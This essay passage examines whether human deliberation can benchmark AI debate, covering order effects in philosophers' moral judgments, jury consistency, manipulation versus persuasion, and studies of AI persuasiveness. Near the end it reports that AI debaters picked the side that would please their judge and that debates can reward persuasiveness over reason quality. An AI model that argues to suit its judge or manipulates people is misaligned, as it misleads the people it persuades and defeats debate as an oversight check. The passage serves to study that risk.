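Gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. Anton Tupa denies that the advisor needs to live the lives, because he thinks she can judge them from factual knowledge. She could then compare two lives side by side, without having to live them in any order. This is plausible for a fact such as how often a hospice fails to control pain, but less plausible for what it is like to depend on a stranger for washing. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, using points to settle ties and cycles, and requires only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise.

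Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an advisor who never makes mistakes, a standard that no moral system could meet. If the advisor may sometimes be wrong, the effect of order is just another source of error. As with Sobel's other examples, this reply works better if the advisor's preferences are an estimate of what Ruth values than if they define it. If they define what is good for Ruth, the two advisors still disagree, but there is nothing for either to be wrong about.

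Yudkowsky discusses this "ordering effect" in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that the right judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after living it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his current values to judge the possible experiences, including that of getting new desires and satisfying them. This would keep the standard from changing with each life the advisor considers. But his current values presumably depend on the order of events in his life so far, so this may only move the path dependence to an earlier stage.

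### Order effects in philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, even though philosophers should be among the people least affected by order, at least on puzzles they teach. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

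The main cases involved a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

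| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people who judged Switch first thought it slightly good, whereas those who had just judged Push or Drop thought it slightly bad. These averages include philosophers and non-philosophers, but the order affected the philosophers no less than the others.

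People who judged Switch second had more to think about, so the difference could partly reflect the extra case. Comparing how the groups rated the pair is fairer, because by the end both had seen the same two cases. Among participants who saw Push and Switch, 24% rated them equally when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

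The order of the cases mattered just as much when participants were told to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to different versions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the rest. Reflection did change their answers in another way, as 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others.

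Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the subject before the experiment were as susceptible to it as those who didn't. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

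The evidence on general principles is more encouraging, because the order in which people consider cases doesn't always affect the principles they endorse afterward. After the boxcar cases, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

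Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers who hadn't yet seen a similar case, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved. When participants had already seen a similar case with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split. Perhaps seeing both wordings made people less influenced by either, in which case the later answer is the better one. Or they may just have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had given a minute before.

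The experiments count against the idea that people can get rid of order effects by knowing the subject and slowing down a little, but they don't show what a month of reflection would do. With that much time, a participant might notice that she had judged Switch harshly only because she was still thinking about the hiker.

### Juries that met twice without knowing it

A jury's deliberation is hard to repeat because its members recognise one another and remember what happened. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) avoided part of this problem in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing the pseudonyms participants saw. The same people could then deliberate together again on a similar case without realising they had met before.

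Juries in the experiment were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to lead the same jury to different decisions. JD Supra, a legal publication, reports that the experiment involved 1,403 people and 259 online trials, and that groups who deliberated by text gave consistent decisions about 63% of the time. Consistency was about 46% when the researchers combined individual decisions into groups that never talked.

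If the decisions were yes-or-no verdicts, a consistency rate of 63% is only 13 percentage points above what coin tosses would produce. A jury with a 75% chance of reaching its usual verdict each time, independently, would be consistent on 62.5% of pairs. Some of the inconsistency may have been reasonable, though, because the two cases were similar but not identical.

Hu and colleagues also found that the consistency came partly from group polarization, in which initial majorities became a consensus. A jury that begins with seven people on one side and three on the other may end up on the majority's side whatever order the arguments come in. Its verdict would then be repeatable, but would depend mostly on who the jurors were. The jurors in the study also knew they had seen a similar case before, even if they didn't recognise each other, and some may have wanted to decide the same way again.

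### Parallel mini-publics

To find out whether a different jury would agree, organisers need parallel mini-publics, which are separate groups from the same population that deliberate on the same question without contact. Bringing back the same jury can't show this. The small groups in a Deliberative Poll are a partial version, because they talk separately and differences between them can reveal the influence of who sat together. But they share the briefing, the expert sessions and the timetable, so comparing them can't show what would have happened if the programme had run in another order.

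Separate juries would have to be fairly numerous. Suppose 70% of a population would support a law after a certain process, regardless of the order. If organisers drew juries of 28 at random, support would still differ by 20 points or more in about one pair in ten, only because the juries contained different people. Selecting jurors by their starting opinions would reduce this difference but not remove it.

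If one order produced 65% support and another 75%, organisers would need about 330 people, or 12 juries of 28, for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying them the £440 that each English juror received would alone cost nearly £300,000. The calculation assumes that jurors vote independently, but they influence one another, so the real number would be higher. Text-based juries like those of Hu and colleagues would be much cheaper, though a short online discussion may have different order effects from eight weeks of meetings.

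Organisers could learn more by varying the length of the process as well as the order. If juries that heard the evidence in different orders disagreed widely after a weekend but largely agreed after three months, forgetting and fatigue would be a likely explanation for the original disagreement. If they still disagreed just as much, there would be more reason to suspect that reflection has several endpoints. Neither result would be conclusive, because three months is still far short of ideal reflection, and the juries might still disagree because they lacked a fact that would have brought them to agree.

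### Averaging over different orders

The obvious way to deal with path dependence is to randomize the order of the arguments and average the results. In the example with two arguments, the average of +2.5 and −1 is +0.75, which has the same sign as the full-force total of +1. This works for any number of arguments if the share of its force that an argument loses depends only on its position. In a random order, each argument is equally likely to take any position, so on average they all lose the same share, and the total shrinks but keeps its sign.

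Averaging across orders can fail if some arguments lose more force than others when they come late. Suppose the argument about freedom is abstract and loses three quarters of its force when Ruth hears it second, whereas a story about a pressured patient moves her equally in either position. Her total is 4 − 3 = +1 if she hears the argument about freedom first and −3 + 1 = −2 if she hears the story first. The average is −0.5, but the total with both at full force is +1. Averaging therefore assumes that there is one ideal verdict and that the effects of order cancel out around it.

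A Pólya urn is an even worse case, because the average share of red balls over many runs is 50%, the same as at the start. If juries worked like urns, averaging hundreds of them would give researchers a precise estimate of what people thought before they deliberated, which a quick survey could also have provided.

Averaging the verdicts reached in different orders can also replace one person's verdict with a group's. Sobel's ice cream taster can try the flavours in several orders because her palate recovers between them. Ruth can hear a story for the first time only once, so researchers have to give the different orders to different people. The average then describes the group, and Ruth's own ideal verdict could be higher or lower.

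Whatever ideal reflection is like, researchers still have a good reason to randomize the order of presentation when scoring AI debates. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are so close that the side presented first wins, both in the debate and before the jury that serves as the benchmark. If the same side goes first in both, the debate and the jury will agree on all 30 for a reason unrelated to the merits. If the two orders are randomized separately, the debate and the jury will agree on only about 15. Randomizing doesn't make either process more accurate, but it removes one source of shared error.

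### Keeping only the verdicts that survive

A stricter approach is to count a deliberated verdict only if people reach it whatever order they consider the arguments in. In the example where the second argument loses half its force, the stronger argument wins in both orders only if it is more than twice as strong as the weaker one. Arguments of +4 and −3 don't meet that condition, so researchers would leave the question out. With +4 and −1, the totals are +3.5 and +1, so they would keep it.

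This approach assumes either that an ideal verdict wouldn't depend on order, or that a question whose answer does depend on order has no ideal verdict worth matching. The first assumption suits someone who believes in a single ideal verdict, but she should expect the approach to exclude some questions that have such a verdict, because real people's limits can make their answers change with the order even when ideal reflection would always reach the same answer. The second suits someone who thinks an answer is right for Ruth only if all her ideal selves would accept it.

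Nobody could test every order, because the English jury's 20 presentations could be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion ways. If organisers tried ten orders at random, with enough people in each to make chance differences unimportant, and got the same verdict every time, they could be 95% confident only that no more than about 26% of the remaining orders would produce the other verdict. Getting the same verdict in every order would also not rule out that the briefing itself was misleading.

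Agreement across orders, like agreement among a person's ideal selves, is most likely on questions that nobody needs help answering. This approach might well exclude a question like the six-month limit, which divided the English jurors evenly. The remaining questions could still help researchers catch a debate format that leads people badly astray, which seems to be their best use.

### Reporting a spread

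Researchers could also report the range of verdicts that different orders produced, which fits the view that a person may have several ideal verdicts. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Yudkowsky similarly says that his original 2004 proposal involved evaluating a spread of possibilities, and that the number of voices is limited only by how many a computer can model.

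The range of verdicts that real juries reach can differ from the range that ideal reflection would produce. It may be too wide because some juries were tired or had a domineering member, or too narrow because they all used the same briefing and came from the same country. Researchers who treat the observed range as the ideal one would have to assume that neither problem was serious. Repeating the juries with the same materials wouldn't reveal whether the range was too narrow.

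Researchers can at least use the spread of results across parallel juries to avoid penalising a debate format for differences that deliberation itself produces. If the juries end with between 55% and 75% in favour of a law, a format that leaves 60% of its judges in favour is within the range, while one that leaves 35% in favour needs an explanation.

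## When persuasion shapes the benchmark

Randomizing the order of presentation removes one source of shared error, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a way of arguing that persuades people however long they have to think. For example, a story about a terrible death in a hospice could win over a debate's judges in 20 minutes and a jury over a weekend. The judges and the jury would then agree, even if ideal reflection would have led to a different conclusion.

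Researchers need some way to distinguish manipulation from the kind of persuasion that occurs when a juror changes her mind because a doctor corrects her. Banning persuasion would rule out both, and a deliberation in which nobody persuaded anybody would be a waste of time.

### Four criteria and the egoist novel

Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists is a hard case for every obvious way of drawing the line.

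Manipulators often lie, but persuasion can also mislead when everything the persuader asserts is true. A film about a real death in a hospice can leave people believing that such deaths are common without anyone saying so. If true assertions were enough to make persuasion legitimate, the film would qualify, and so would the novel, which contains no falsehoods. If we instead required persuaders to tell the whole truth, only someone who supplied full information would count as legitimate, and no speaker at a weekend event can do that.

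Another criterion is whether the person would have responded differently if the reasons had been worse. Suppose a retired nurse tells Ruth about a patient who died in agony because the ward had run out of morphine. If Ruth would be just as moved after learning that this happened in 1962, the story isn't affecting her as evidence about hospices today. Researchers could check this by telling only some listeners the date. The criterion is harder to apply to the novel. Suppose it converts people by showing how free and cheerful a selfish life can be. An egoist would say its readers have responded to an excellent reason, while the altruist would say the pleasures of selfishness were never a reason to neglect anyone. They disagree about what counts as a reason because they have different values, and the novel changes those values.

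Later approval is too easy to get, as Carlsmith's remark about self-ratification suggests. Approval in advance is harder to get, since the altruist would refuse to open the novel if he knew what it would do to him. But a slave owner in 1850 might also have refused to read a novel that would make him an abolitionist, and most people today would think he should have read it.

The remaining criterion is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. *On the limits of idealized values* credits this criterion to a discussion with Carl Shulman. Carlsmith imagines a fiery orator called Bob and a complicated pattern of pixels, either of which could convince a person of anything. If Bob can talk people into supporting assisted dying on Monday and into opposing it on Tuesday, we learn very little about assisted dying from his success on Monday.

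Carlsmith finds problems with this criterion too. People become attached to the town they grow up in, and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, but few would call this brainwashing. Some ideas may also take hold because of their content, so that nobody could substitute another message. If the novel works only because it is about egoism, it passes the test, but the altruist has as much reason to fear it as before.

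Persuasion can also work without words. In another of Carlsmith's cases, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard doing so as the highest good. Their brains respond to a strong reward, much as they do to travel, good food or falling in love. The experience involves no claims to check for truth. A user may say that she never knew how good life could be, though someone who hasn't tried the machine may call the change an addiction.

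None of the four criteria settles whether the novel enlightens its readers or corrupts them, but two of them suggest experiments on ordinary arguments. Researchers can weaken an argument's reasons and see whether people still change their minds, or argue the other side with the same persuasive skill and see whether people adopt that side instead.

### What moves people in real deliberations

In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo argues that the case for deliberation depends on how it changes opinions, not just on whether it does. If people change their minds because of social power or conformity, deliberation may worsen existing inequalities.

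A public meeting in 2010 provides good evidence that participants influence one another, because the organiser, AmericaSpeaks, seated them at random. On 26 June, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities discussed the federal budget at tables of about ten. They answered questions about six ways to reduce the deficit when they arrived and again at the end of the day. The more conservative a person's tablemates were at the start, the further she tended to move in a conservative direction, and liberal tablemates had the opposite effect. People at the same table also moved together on particular policies, such as cutting defence spending, in ways that their general politics didn't explain. Contrary to Sunstein's account of group polarization, conservatives at conservative tables didn't become especially extreme.

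Part of each person's final opinion therefore depended on which table she got by chance. She may still have been responding to good arguments, since a table with more conservatives presumably heard more of the conservative case. Participants answered the second survey in private, which makes mere conformity less likely. Those who found the discussion informative tended to become more supportive of policies they would normally oppose, spending cuts for liberals and taxing the rich for conservatives. This is encouraging, but having just changed their minds may have affected how informative they found the discussion.

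Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analysed transcripts of an online Deliberative Poll from January 2004. The transcripts covered 264 people in 15 groups, who met for five one-hour discussions of issues such as Iraq and free trade. Coders rated how well speakers justified each of 2,332 statements and noted which ones were aimed at a particular person. Speakers gave some justification for 89% of the 821 statements aimed at one person, compared with 69% of the 1,511 addressed to the whole group.

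People who received more of these personal, justified arguments changed their opinions more. On all four issues that Westwood could analyse, each argument from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the listener's opinion on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the four issues. Learning more facts made almost no difference, perhaps because the issues were already familiar.

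Nobody assigned these arguments at random, so speakers may have aimed them at people who were already wavering. Westwood also had too few statements at some levels of justification to compare them, so he grouped weak and sophisticated justifications together. His results suggest that people shift their opinions when someone gives them reasons personally, but they don't show whether better reasons produce larger shifts.

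Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyse the quality of arguments on a larger scale in *Beyond Polarization*. They use transcripts from a 2021 online event with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions, where 617 people in 116 small groups discussed eight proposals on politics, climate and the economy. AI models rated 6,232 statements for novelty, justification and support for the proposal, with support scored from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). Where a group's statements were on average one point more supportive, its members' opinions of the proposal rose by an extra 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who said nothing about the proposal, they rose by an extra 1.2 points.

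This link was stronger in groups that justified their statements more. In groups that scored one point above average on the five-point justification scale, the 1.6 points rose to about 2.1. Novel arguments made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments, and advise organisers to encourage participants to give reasons.

However, the AI model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The retired nurse's story would score well, while a careful argument without an example might score badly. So we would expect the same result whether good reasons or vivid stories persuade people. Goyal and colleagues also point out that they can't show causation. The briefing might have changed people's opinions before the discussion, and that change would then explain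 their supportive statements.

Another proposed sign of real reconsideration is opinion mixing. If people reconsider a proposal for themselves, their order from most to least keen should change, whereas if everyone drifts in the same direction, it should stay the same. In a 2022 event about rules for virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the order changed more among those who deliberated than in a control group. The gap on a typical question was small. About 62 of every 100 pairs of participants were in the same order in both surveys, compared with about 65 in the control group. The result was similar on 69 of 71 questions, which counts against a uniform drift. But the order would also change if small groups pulled their members in different directions, whether through evidence or charm.

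Neblo's own experiment looked more directly at whom people follow. In 1995, students formed 54 groups of five and discussed affirmative action, whether gay people should serve in the military, and a flat income tax. The students in each group already knew one another and had said whose opinions they respected, whom they trusted, who their friends were, and whom they spent the most time with. The groups had no moderator and had to reach a decision. Five weeks later, each student answered the same questions alone.

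On two of the three issues, students ended up closer to the groupmates whose opinions they respected. Friendship, trust and time spent together had no detectable effect. Neblo finds this reassuring, because respect for someone's opinions is at least related to that person's judgment. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the respected groupmates had heard the same discussion, and one good argument could have moved them all.

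The recordings of the discussions are more helpful. Before talking, 113 of the students thought affirmative action was always wrong, but only 68 did afterwards. Students who held this view usually began by attacking quotas, and had little left to say once others showed that most of the options didn't involve quotas. They seem to have responded to reasons, because their objection lost its force when they saw that it didn't apply to most of the options.

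The discussions of tax were much worse. The students knew little about the subject, and more than a third of the groups confused a flat tax with a simpler one. People with dominant personalities strongly influenced their group's decision on this issue, but not on the other two. Members of racial minorities also had less influence on it than white students. If this pattern is general, a weekend with a thin briefing would be more vulnerable to forceful speakers, and making it longer wouldn't necessarily help.

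### How persuasive AI systems have become

An AI debater may be a more forceful speaker than anyone at a mini-public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

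| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers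 at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply quickly. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, whereas AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is partly good news, since it suggests AI persuades by giving people more facts and arguments, not by a trick no human could match. But a reader who receives five times as many words from one side can't check every claim, and may be persuaded by the quantity.

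Each of these conversations had one persuader, whereas AI debate gives each side its own system. If the two systems are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out. The experiment also doesn't show how far the same AI could have moved people in the opposite direction, because the debaters picked the positions in advance. So we can't tell from it whether AI's advantage depends on the content of its case.

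Factors unrelated to content may still influence a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the 2025 study of debates on subjective questions, found that the second speaker had a clear advantage when debaters took turns. The researchers also described the judge to each AI debater and let it choose a side. The debaters tended to choose the side that would suit the judge over the one they had earlier preferred. They were more persuasive when they defended the position they had preferred, but their arguments against it got higher ratings for quality in side-by-side comparisons. If the more persuasive argument isn't the one rated higher, a debate can reward something other than the quality of the reasons.

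An effect that faded within an hour would be no threat to a weekend benchmark. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the figures in the table don't show how long the changes lasted. Earlier research suggests that some would last for weeks. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect was just as large two months later. In political experiments that Hackenburg and other colleagues published in 2025, roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. But a lasting effect doesn't show that the persuasion was legitimate, because people can believe a false claim for years if nobody corrects it.

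### AI inside the deliberation

So far, the comparison has been between AI debate and deliberation among people, but AI can easily help shape the benchmark too. Organisers who are short of time may ask a language model to draft a balanced briefing on assisted dying. If the debaters are built on the same model, the briefing and the debate may frame the question in the same way, emphasise the same considerations and omit the same ones. The debate and the weekend would then agree more often than they should, even if every sentence in the briefing were accurate and each side got the same number of pages.

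A mediator has more influence than a briefing, because it responds to what participants say. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. Members write down their opinions, and the system drafts statements that the group might endorse. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and puts forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

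Suppose a group divided over assisted dying agrees on little except that vulnerable patients need protection. A mediator could write that the law should permit assisted dying as long as it protects vulnerable patients, or that the law should not change until someone has shown that it can protect them. Many members might accept either statement, although one leads to a vote for legalisation and the other to a vote against it. They can object to the wording, but they will be discussing a sentence that the mediator chose.

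Like a debater that learns to win over judges, a system that looks for the statement people are most likely to endorse succeeds when people approve of what it writes. But a statement can win approval because it is vague, whereas Habermas required agreement to rest on reasons that each participant finds convincing. To find out how much the mediator matters, organisers could give some groups a human mediator and others an AI one, then compare how the members vote in private.

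Participants may also consult AI on their own. The English jury met over eight weeks, and jurors who wanted to know more about palliative care between sessions could have asked a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people now use one every week. Organisers can choose their own briefing and mediator, but they can't control what jurors read at home. A process that lasts months is more exposed to this than a single weekend in a hotel, so trying to improve the benchmark by making it longer would also increase the exposure.

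### Swapping the stronger advocate

Researchers can measure one kind of undue influence without knowing the right verdict. They choose two advocates, one clearly more persuasive than the other, and randomly assign them to opposing sides. The same pair argues in a short debate before one group and at a weekend deliberation before another. An ideal reasoner would consider the best case for each side no matter who presented it, so swapping the advocates should not change her verdict.

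The percentages below are invented. They show support for a law on assisted dying in each condition, with two possible results for the weekend.

| | After a short debate | After a weekend that reduces the influence | After a weekend that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advocate argues for the law | 61% | 53% | 63% |
| Stronger advocate argues against it | 41% | 48% | 43% |
| **Effect of the swap** | **20 points** | **5 points** | **20 points** |

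In the first weekend result, deliberation removed three quarters of the advocate's influence. Perhaps people found the weaker advocate's best arguments for themselves, or noticed that the stronger one was avoiding a question. In the second, participants spent two days on the question and still followed the better performer as much as the judges did after 20 minutes. Researchers who used the participants' verdict as a benchmark would reward debates that left judges just as susceptible to the better performer.

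Even the smaller effect could matter if researchers count only which side wins. Support of 53% and support of 48% produce opposite majorities, so on a close question the stronger advocate would decide the weekend's verdict as well as the debate's. Comparing the percentages would be better. As with the order of presentation, researchers should decide separately for the debate and the weekend which side gets the stronger advocate. If the same side had the stronger advocate in both, and the weekend didn't reduce the influence, each judge's and each participant's chance of supporting the law would both be ten points above the middle or both be ten points below it. This would add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the covariance of their errors, a third of what was enough to cancel Format A's ten-point advantage in the earlier example. With the smaller weekend effect, it would add only 0.0025.

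The researchers need a weaker advocate with less skill but the same knowledge, since otherwise swapping the advocates also changes what people learn. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest using the same AI system for both advocates and limiting one copy to short, slow replies. That limit reduced the system's persuasive effect by 4.2 points on the 100-point scale. If the effects of opposing advocates add up, moving the unrestricted copy from one side to the other would change average agreement by about eight points. An effect of 20 points would therefore need a bigger difference in skill.

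The test also requires a lot of people and time. Researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of telling a 20-point effect from a five-point one, and half of those people would have to give up a weekend. In practice, they would need more participants, because participants influence one another. They would also need several pairs of advocates, because one pair may be unusual.

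If support barely changes when the stronger advocate switches sides, that doesn't always mean people have deliberated well. They may have ignored both advocates and voted as they had always intended to. So researchers should also change something that ought to matter, as the criterion of sensitivity to reasons suggests. Half the groups could consider a bill that requires the patient's consent, and half the same bill without that requirement. If support were 30 points lower without the requirement, but only five points lower when the stronger advocate changed sides, participants would be responding much more to the bill than to the advocate. If neither change had any effect, the weekend would have protected people from skilled advocates only by making them unresponsive to good reasons as well.

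Swapping advocates can't reveal an influence that both sides share. Suppose both advocates argue about how much pain a dying patient should have to bear, and neither asks how the law would affect disabled people who aren't dying. Voters who follow either advocate will overlook the same thing, so the swap could have no effect. Swapping also can't reveal the influence of a mistaken figure in the briefing that neither advocate questions, or of a mediator who steers every group towards compromise.

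The test also misses any unfair advantage that comes from one side's case itself. If stories of terrible deaths move people far more than stories of relatives pressuring patients, the side with the stories of deaths will benefit no matter who tells them. The egoist novel would pass the test for the same reason if its power comes from what it says about egoism, not from how well anyone presents it.

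Researchers can look for some of these influences by varying other parts of the programme. They could have two teams write the briefing independently, replace the films with written accounts in half of the groups, or describe the law as "assisted suicide" to some participants and "assisted dying" to others. If a change that shouldn't matter changes the participants' verdict, they have found a weakness in the benchmark. But they can only vary a framing that someone has noticed, so one that all the designers take for granted will be in every version of the programme.
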